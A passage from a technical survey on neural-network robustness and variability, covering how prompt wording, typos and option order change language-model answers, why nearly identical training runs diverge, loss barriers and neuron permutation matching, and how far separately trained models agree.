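All these guarantees depend on a definition of "small" that often doesn't match what people see. If a picture that is black on the left and white on the right is shifted sideways by one pixel, one column of 224 pixels changes completely. That changes 672 values and moves the picture a distance of about 26, which is 22 times the radius of 1.16, though nobody would notice the shift. Rotation, fog and a change of lighting can move a picture even further, and rewording a question is a similarly large change for a language model.

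Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which small rotations and shifts caused networks to make errors, and changing only hue and saturation cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Protection against one type of change may not extend to another. When the team trained networks on pictures partly covered by coloured masks, the networks learned to cope with masks of new shapes but not new colours. A certificate can cover rotation, but only if its designers specify the range of angles in advance.

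A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, but it is wrong about every picture of anything else. And a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may fail on a real computer, where rounding can change the answer at the edge of the certified distance, so verification has to allow for rounding error.

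## How much do ordinary differences in wording and format matter?

Two people who want the same thing from a language model rarely type the same words. One may make a typo, mention an irrelevant detail, list the options in another order, or write about Priya instead of Anna. Such differences aren't meant to cause mistakes, and most human readers would answer both versions alike. In current models, these variations often change the average score by only a few points, but they change many individual answers.

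### How a steady average can hide changed answers

Studies use three main measures. The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of several wordings or formats. The flip rate is the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer. Consistency across paraphrases is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer.

If a model answers "yes" to five wordings of a question and "no" to a sixth, the question counts as a flip, but 10 of its 15 pairs of wordings still get the same answer. Flip rates therefore tend to rise with the number of wordings, which makes them hard to compare between studies. Within one study, the choice between flip rate and pairwise disagreement may matter little. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that read medical images, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94 and ranked the models in the same order.

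The spread can miss changes in individual answers completely, as in this invented test of ten questions:

| Questions | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The spread is zero, but four of the ten answers (40%) changed between right and wrong. That is the most that could have changed, because each wording produces only two errors and every changed answer is an error under one of them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives the general limit: with K versions of each question and an average accuracy of A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A). If errors under the two wordings were unrelated, 32% of the answers would change (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

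*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added distracting statements to logic problems. GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of them and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy barely changed even though 29% of its results did. Some of those results might have changed anyway, because a hosted model can answer identical requests differently. Careful studies measure this background variation or limit it with greedy decoding.

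### Early results and the scoring objection

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its capital letters, spaces and separators. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Over more than 50 tasks and several models, the average spread was about 10 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

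Part of such a spread can come from the program that marks the answers. If a prompt labels its options (1) to (4) but the program looks for "B", it will mark a correct reply of "(2)" as wrong. Another common method compares only the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, without using its reply.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much this matters with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. Under the probability method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH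 benchmark, where the usual marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were about as stable with that program as with the language model judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy, but their own human check shows that many individual answers still changed between right and wrong. People marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and they judged the answers by meaning, so rigid scoring cannot explain the changes. All 12 replies got the same verdict on 73% of the questions. The figure was only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

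### Measurements on newer models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used greedy decoding to test 13 models on about 2,800 factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. In samples from the four benchmarks, human annotators confirmed that 92% to 98% of the question pairs had exactly the same meaning.

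Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points, but on up to 23% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. The 23% was for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, although its accuracy there was the same whether measured by the original wording or by the most common result. For GPT-4.1, the share was 3% on school mathematics and 14% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

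Text that has nothing to do with the question can have the same effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question, compared 20 answers with this text to 20 without it, and subtracted the difference that random sampling alone would produce. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on four benchmarks, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 4 to 12 points. The corresponding fall was 7 to 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 53 points for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, although Mistral-Large-3's average dropped by only 3 points.

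Even ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect. Zhang and colleagues also could not identify questions that were fragile for every model. On one benchmark, the changes in different models had an average correlation of 0.00, so a question that the nonsense made harder for one model was no more likely to become harder for another.

Typing errors and similar damage to words do lower average accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average loss in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each type.

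| Models | Typing errors, spacing, missing or split words | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Six open models | 7.1 to 9.4 | 5.4 to 21.6 | 0 to 1.2 |

The commercial models were therefore better than the open ones at ignoring stray symbols, but not clearly better at reading damaged words. The low figures for paraphrases may make the models look more robust than they are, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions more regular. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, which matters to anyone who chooses a model from a leaderboard.

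The order of the options also matters. In *MisleadQA* (2026), only 62% of the answers that were right under the original order stayed right under two further orders. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are built to choose from a list. Renaming or reordering the options changed 14% to 30% of the open language models' classifications, but only 2% to 8% for three of the decision models. A fourth, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, always gave the same decision for identical requests, but when the order changed, at least 92% of its changed decisions went to the option now listed first.

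A prompt's wording can also change the character of open-ended writing, where there is no single right answer. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature on another planet and scored how novel its structure was. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the prompt. The highest average came from a prompt that used "organism" and "a planet other than Earth". Those words may suggest something stranger than "creature" does, so part of the difference could be a sensible response to the prompt.

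### Are larger models and reasoning models steadier?

Larger models' results usually vary less with wording on mathematics questions, but the trend is less clear on factual ones. The table gives Faghih and colleagues' results for models in the Qwen3 family. "Mixed results" is the share of questions whose result changed with the wording.

| Weights (billions) | School mathematics: accuracy | School mathematics: mixed results | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: mixed results |
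|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62.7% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| 1.7 | 83.1% | 31.7% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| 8 | 93.2% | 20.8% | 3.0% | 35.6% |
| 14 | 94.6% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 94.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 35.5% |

The smallest model looks steady on SimpleQA only because it almost never gets a question right. The others often switch between a wrong answer and declining to answer, which count as different results. Among small open models from several families, *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness.

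Training a model to follow instructions can make it more sensitive to irrelevant text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this training raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5%. But the drop caused by irrelevant text also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

Whether reasoning helps depends on the disturbance. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning, the loss on the worst-affected tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. A model can catch an arithmetic slip by reworking it, but more thinking may not help it recall a fact. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with a little reasoning, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce its worst losses further. At high effort, most of its calculation errors disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied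 the wrong rule.

Reasoning does little to protect against typing errors and may even make their effect worse. Romanou and colleagues found that damaged words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning on, 1.6 times the drop with it off, although its accuracy on clean text was about the same in both modes. Filler words did almost no harm in the same study.

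Irrelevant details do more harm when they look relevant. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam, and 37 of 38 models became less accurate. Models that reasoned lost as much accuracy as the others.

### Why the same meaning can be a large change

A language model's software splits text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one. "Doctor" and "physician" therefore have different vectors despite their similar meanings. A misspelling such as "docotr" may split into several tokens that seldom occur together, and the extra tokens shift the position of every later word.

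The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. If the vectors for two related words are 60 degrees apart, the distance between them is 1, the same as the length of each vector. Rounding errors are tiny by comparison. The network has to learn from examples that such different inputs should lead to the same answer, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will do so for every sentence.

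Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied what happens to this difference inside the network. If h is the internal vector for one wording, Δh the difference between the two wordings and g the derivative of the correct answer's log probability with respect to h, then approximately

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ between the two wordings grew from nearly 0 to about 70 through the layers. The derivatives shrank, but the product still rose. The network therefore did not bring the wordings together, whereas Liu and Chu's image classifier moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

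The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 but not the language model's, so some of the growth may only reflect longer vectors. The formula is also reliable only for small differences, and a high upper limit allows a large change in the answer without proving that one occurs. In a more direct test, they removed the difference at one layer, and this consistently made the output less sensitive.

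Whether the remaining difference changes the answer depends largely on the margin, as with rounding. Across 41 open models and model versions, Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed answers mostly where the two leading options had similar probabilities. More accurate models also changed their answers less often, which the limit K(1 − A) did not fully explain.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

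The simplest remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and take a vote. In Faghih and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, voting was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the average single wording for every model, but it beat the original wording for only one of the 13 models. On SimpleQA, it beat the average wording only for GPT-4.1. Voting helps when a model is right under most wordings, but it discards the correct answer when the model is right under only two of six.

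The group also let models write their own paraphrases before answering, and reported more correct SimpleQA answers for six of seven models, but wrong answers increased too. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it declined to answer less often. The share of its attempted answers that were correct fell.

For multiple-choice questions, Ok and colleagues combined the probabilities from one order of the options and its reverse. This doubled the number of queries and removed about a third of the flips, though some of those disappeared because the combined method chose the same wrong option in both orders. Correcting for a model's general preference for certain letters removed almost no flips.

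Some methods combine the next-token probabilities from different wordings of a prompt instead of combining the finished answers. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) found that a plain average of these probabilities tended to produce worse text, because the chosen token was sometimes likely under only some of the wordings.

Running a model on each extra wording takes computing time, and the new wording may not mean quite the same thing as the original. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured both problems in models that control robots. Four wordings took 2.98 times as much computation as one, even when the system processed them together. One author judged that 32% of the paraphrases changed the robot's task, although an automatic judge had accepted them.

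Repeating one prompt reduces variance but not bias, as with o4-mini, whereas each new wording has its own bias. Varied prompts can still be better if they serve different purposes. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), 12 prompts for finding different faults in a proof outperformed 12 repetitions of the best single prompt.

Training for consistency takes more computation at the start but adds none to each query. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with up to 8 billion weights on many phrasings of each task and tested them on new kinds of task. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how closely its words matched the reference answer. The most reliable method used only one phrasing in each training step. It raised the score under the worst phrasing from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B.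 On Llama-3.1-8B, several of the methods lowered the score under the worst phrasing.

More elaborate methods that directly penalise a model for treating two phrasings differently rarely did better, because their improvements did not carry over to new tasks. With every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of performance. The performance scores depend partly on the form of the reply, so the scoring objection applies to some of this gap.

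Finding the best phrasing doesn't solve the problem either, because a phrasing that helps with one question can hurt with another. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variation in individual results came from particular combinations of phrasing and example. Different phrasings also pushed many weights in opposite directions during training. When Sadrieh combined the updates to reduce this conflict, the variation between phrasings of the same question fell by nearly half in the fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

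Clef, one of the decision models, comes with software that sorts the options before the model reads them, so the order in which a user lists them cannot affect the answer. This sorting takes almost no computation. Ordinary software can also remove double spaces and standardize capital letters where they carry no meaning, but it has no comparable way to reduce every paraphrase to one standard sentence.

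## Why do nearly identical training runs end at different weights?

Training repeatedly maps a network's weights to new ones, and a tiny difference between two runs can grow along the way. In its simplest form, one step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·g(θₜ, bₜ),

where θₜ is the list of all the weights after t steps, bₜ is the batch of training examples for that step, g is the derivative of the error on that batch, and η is the learning rate. A run may repeat this step tens of thousands of times. Many training programs also carry a memory of earlier derivatives from step to step. Adam, a common method for language models, keeps two such numbers for every weight, so two networks with equal weights but different memories take different next steps.

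Two runs of the same program can differ because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Image training usually also crops or mirrors each picture at random, which is called augmentation. Setting a seed fixes all of these, but rounding can still vary unless engineers switch to deterministic arithmetic.

### One bit among the starting weights

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of variation matters. For each source, they trained a 14-layer classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, holding the other sources fixed. To find the smallest change that would have the same effect, they then tried moving one randomly chosen first-layer weight to the next number that the 32-bit format can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

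| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pictures on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The one-bit change had almost the same effect as new starting weights. In one example, the accuracies of the original and the altered network differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Their final accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%. This explains why the other sources of variation have such similar effects. Each changes at least one bit, and the instability of training amplifies the difference. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task, where predictions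 differed on 0.30% of the test pictures after a one-bit change, compared with 0.56% for all sources together.

In a network without a hidden layer, by contrast, one-bit changes altered none of the test predictions, and the weights stayed extremely close to those of the original run throughout training. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

The curvature of the error, its second derivative, determines whether a small gap between two runs grows or shrinks. Suppose the runs see the same batches but differ by a small amount δ in one weight. After one step the gap is about (1 − ηh)·δ, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the gap, because both runs are moving towards the bottom of the same valley. A curvature of −2 widens it by 20%, because the runs are moving down opposite sides of a ridge. A curvature above 2/η,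 here 20, also widens it, because each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands farther from it than it started. Hidden layers create ridges, which the error of a linear classifier doesn't have.

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) gives an example with a single weight w and the error w⁴/4 − w²/2. This error has two equally low points, at −1 and 1, with a peak between them at 0. If one run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between them grows by about 10% per step at first. After 100 steps, one run is very close to 1 and the other to −1. From then on, small disturbances to either run die out.

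Herrmann and colleagues changed training to avoid the ridges, so that no step moved along a direction of negative curvature, and the networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. Calculating every curvature at every step takes so much computation that they could only test this on very small networks.

### Copying a network and disturbing one copy

The 2021 experiments changed the weights only before training began. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitivity changes as training proceeds:

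1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two copies stayed exactly identical, so any difference at the end came from the perturbation alone.

Their main measure was the loss barrier, the largest rise in error on the straight line between the two sets of weights. If L is the error and the finished networks have weights θ_A and θ_B, then

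barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ].

At α = 0.5, the formula evaluates the plain average of the two networks' weights. If both networks have an error of 0.1 and their average has an error of 2.1, the barrier is at least 2. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same valley of low error, usually called a basin.

Most of the experiments used a 20-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. A perturbation at the start led to large barriers even if it was only 0.01% of the size of the starting weights. Changing a single weight was enough, even though this change was well below the usual effect of hardware rounding. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied after 125 steps, or 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, a perturbation had to be about 10% as large as the starting weights to produce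 a barrier.

Another result from Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with this. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then introduced random variation, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. But they kept adding new variation until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed a network only once. The studies also measured different things, and two networks in the same basin can still answer some questions differently. A network can therefore recover from a single small disturbance long before its training becomes reproducible.

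Kwok and colleagues tried to make the start of training more stable. Using a wider network with fewer layers and about as many weights lowered the barriers. Extending warm-up, the period when the learning rate gradually rises to its full value, from 2% to 20% of training also lowered them. Combining the two changes lowered them further, but perturbations at the start still caused barriers. In the main text, Kwok and colleagues write that larger batches make training more stable and that weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) makes it less stable, but in the appendix they write the reverse.

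### When the network has already been trained

Engineers often fine-tune a network that someone else has trained, which means training it a little further on a new task. This is usually much more stable than training from random weights. Kwok and colleagues took a 50-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and found no measurable barrier after perturbations of up to 1% of the starting scale, so the runs ended in the same basin. Their weights were still far apart, at a distance of about 39 after a perturbation of 0.001% and about 40 after one of 1%.

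Longer pretraining, the first stage of training on general data, sometimes made language models less stable in fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo-1B, a newer model, also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics. They speculate that a heavily pretrained model may fit its original data so closely that it becomes brittle.

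Sensitive periods can also come well after the start of pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000, they made a copy, perturbed its weights by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and continued training both versions on the same data. After 200 steps, the two versions had different top tokens at 35.7% of positions, though their average error was nearly the same. After 1,000 steps, the top tokens differed at about 27% of positions. When a similar perturbation was made at step 4,000, they differed at only 1% to 1.5% of positions after the same number of steps.

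Near-ties probably explain much of the high figure. On a test of physical common sense, the perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably nearly undecided on many questions. The effect was much smaller in a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo model, where the top token differed at about 2.3% of positions.

Liu and colleagues also devised a score to predict when training would be sensitive, but the learning rate alone predicted this better. Across ten points in one run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' later training steps differed, compared with 0.64 for the score. This fits the formula for δ, in which a larger learning rate η makes a ridge push runs apart faster. Perturbing only Adam's memory had about as much effect as perturbing the weights. When Liu and colleagues damped training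 during the sensitive periods, the share of differing top tokens fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, but the model's error on new text rose from 3.92 to 4.03.

Repeating a training run from the same seed may not reproduce the same behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which requests 1-billion-parameter models refused after the same safety training. The models' refusal profiles correlated at 0.985 for copies of one pretraining run, 0.844 for reruns from the same seed and 0.814 for runs from different seeds.

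### How far the comparison with chaos holds

Kwok and colleagues did not find the exponential growth of textbook chaos that "butterfly effect" suggests, either in the distance between the weights or in the barrier during training. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were also almost the same. With exponential growth at a fixed rate, a gap that began a thousand times smaller would stay a thousand times smaller until the larger one levelled off.

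Herrmann and colleagues measured positive Lyapunov exponents early in the training of their small networks, but the exponents fell towards zero as training went on. Later in training, the distance between runs fitted the formula √(αt² + βt), where t is the number of steps and α and β are constants. The first term describes a steady drift apart and the second a random walk. The distance was still growing when the experiments ended, well after accuracy had stopped improving, so it's unclear whether the weights stay within a bounded region, as chaos requires.

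The gap between nearly identical training runs can grow exponentially at unusually high learning rates. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons on handwritten digits, using all 60,000 training pictures at every step so that nothing was random. At a learning rate of 10, gaps grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent was 0.68, so a gap nearly doubled at each step. They found no such growth at low learning rates.

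This sensitivity coincided with faster learning. The network reached 90% accuracy in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the point where almost every starting position showed exponential growth. Training can therefore be chaotic for a while, in the loose sense of rapid separation, but "sensitive" describes ordinary training better.

### Different weights, same function

Two networks with very different weights can still compute the same function, for instance if they differ only in the order of their neurons. A network with one input x and two hidden ReLU neurons multiplies x by each neuron's incoming weight, applies ReLU, multiplies the results by the outgoing weights and adds them up. Network B below is network A with its hidden neurons swapped.

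| Network | Neuron 1: incoming, outgoing | Neuron 2: incoming, outgoing | Output for x = 4 | Output for x = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | −1, 3 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 2.5 | 0, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but a network with the average of their weights outputs zero for every input. If A's outputs are correct, a high loss barrier separates A and B even though they compute the same function.

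A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, which gives a network with three layers of 512 neurons about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent sets of weights (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*). Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that neuron order accounts for the barriers between separately trained networks. If so, reordering the neurons of one network should bring most pairs into the same basin.

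Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by reordering B's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to A's. In the example above, one swap reduces the squared distance from 10 to zero. Finding the best order in a deep network is computationally intractable, so their fastest program reorders one layer at a time until no single layer can be improved, which takes seconds to minutes. This method removed the barrier between separately trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained on ImageNet. They also constructed sets of weights for which no reordering removes the barrier. The conjecture can therefore hold only for solutions like those that ordinary training finds.

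Some of the success of matching may come from the width of the networks. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP* that the success on CIFAR-10 required networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal. When they tested 20-layer networks at normal and double width, barriers stayed large even after matching. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that averaging sufficiently wide networks without reordering them produced a network that performed as well as the originals.

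Part of the remaining barrier comes from the averaging. If the signals of two matched neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, their average has a variance of only 0.8, and such losses can add up from layer to layer. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues call this variance collapse. Their method, REPAIR, rescales the signals after matching. It reduced the barrier by 74% for a 50-layer network on ImageNet and by 90% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

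Transformers have further symmetries. Rotating a vector doesn't change its root mean square, so in a network with RMSNorm, rotating the internal vectors can leave the output unchanged if the neighbouring weights are rotated to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used these broader symmetries to match small image transformers to each other, which reduced the barriers between them to zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

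A curved path of low error may connect two networks even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third neuron with an outgoing weight of zero. Its incoming weight can change without affecting the output, so it can become a copy of neuron 1. Neuron 1's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the copy, with the sum held constant, which frees neuron 1 to become a copy of neuron 2. A few more such moves complete the swap, and the output never changes. Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that curved paths connect most or all good solutions. They used straight lines partly because averaging two networks' weights works only if the error stays low on the line between them.

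### Why matching failed in the 2025 study

Kwok and colleagues also applied Ainsworth and colleagues' neuron-matching method to their pairs of perturbed and unperturbed networks, but it did not lower the barriers at all. They conclude that the perturbations probably led to real differences in function, because in other studies matching had at least reduced the barriers between networks with different starting weights. The two networks in each pair also started with their neurons in the same order, so there was less reason to expect them to differ only by a reordering.

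The argument is plausible but not conclusive. The method finds a good order of neurons but not necessarily the best one, and Kiss and colleagues showed that it often leaves large barriers in networks of ordinary width. Comparing the networks' answers is a more direct test. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, networks whose starting weights differed by one bit disagreed on about one test picture in ten, and reordering neurons could not cause that.

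## Do separate training runs learn the same function?

Training runs with different seeds end at weights that are far apart, but different weights can compute the same function. Two trained networks can be compared in three increasingly strict ways. They have equal scores if they get the same share of a test right, equal answers if they reply identically to every question on it, and equal functions only if they give the same output for every possible input. Two networks with equal scores can differ on many answers, as can one network given two wordings of a prompt. Even networks that agree on every test question may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

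### Nearly equal scores

On familiar data, overall scores hardly vary between training runs. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-weight model five times on 200 million tokens, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082, or a difference of about 0.8% in the typical probability of the correct token. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

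The models were not identical, though, since averaging their logits lowered the loss, and averaging identical models would have left it unchanged. A single model of this size has a loss of about 3.60 on Kim and colleagues' fitted curve. Averaging three separately trained models brought the loss below 3.43, which is the loss they estimate for one infinitely large model trained on the same text.

Larger models also get similar scores from run to run. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-weight models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The table shows the results for five of their 13 tests.

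| Test | Questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 |

The scores vary most on the smallest tests, which suggests that much of the variation is luck with particular questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, had already shown this for image classifiers by training the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points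 better than average on the other.

Mistakes on different pictures were almost independent. One picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If these successes were unrelated, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and the measured figure was 21.8%. When εᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong and n is the number of pictures, independent mistakes give a variance in accuracy of

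(1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The remainder, √(0.149² − 0.145²) or about 0.03 points, is roughly how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Networks that Jordan trained for only four passes through the data, instead of 64, differed more in real quality, by 0.52 points.

### Answers that still differ

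Separately trained networks with equal accuracy can disagree on individual pictures, and their error rate predicts how often. Yiding Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that among pictures that 30% of the networks label "cat", about 30% are cats. Suppose a share q of the networks calls each picture in a group a cat and the rest call it a dog. If a share q of the pictures are cats, a randomly chosen network is right with probability q² + (1 − q)². Two randomly chosen networks agree with the same probability, so the rate of disagreement equals the error rate. This explains why Summers and Dinneen's networks, which were about 90% accurate, disagreed on about 10.7% of the test pictures.

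With two possible answers, the same reasoning gives a standard deviation in accuracy of √(error rate/2n). For PIQA, that is 0.79 points, twice what Madaan and colleagues measured. Their language models therefore probably agreed with each other more often than they were right, and so shared many mistakes.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured agreement between language models directly. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped during training. To compare individual answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

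κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is when models guess evenly among four options, two models chose the same option on about 62.5% of the questions. These are small models that often have to guess, so larger ones may agree more.

### How agreement rises and falls during training

Comparing only the chosen answers misses differences in probability. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token distributions of five seeds from the same collection, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), then

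KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)].

The KL divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. With two tokens, it is 0.02 between probabilities of 60/40 and 50/50, and 0.37 between 90/10 and 50/50. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in a text, and found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models have learned | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
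| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | First uses of the preceding text | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Better use of the preceding text | Rises slowly in the larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models' predictions were improving while becoming less alike. This can happen because models that have learned only word frequencies all make the same poor predictions. After "The capital of France is", they might predict "the". If one then learns to predict "Paris" and another doesn't, the first has improved but the two now differ more.

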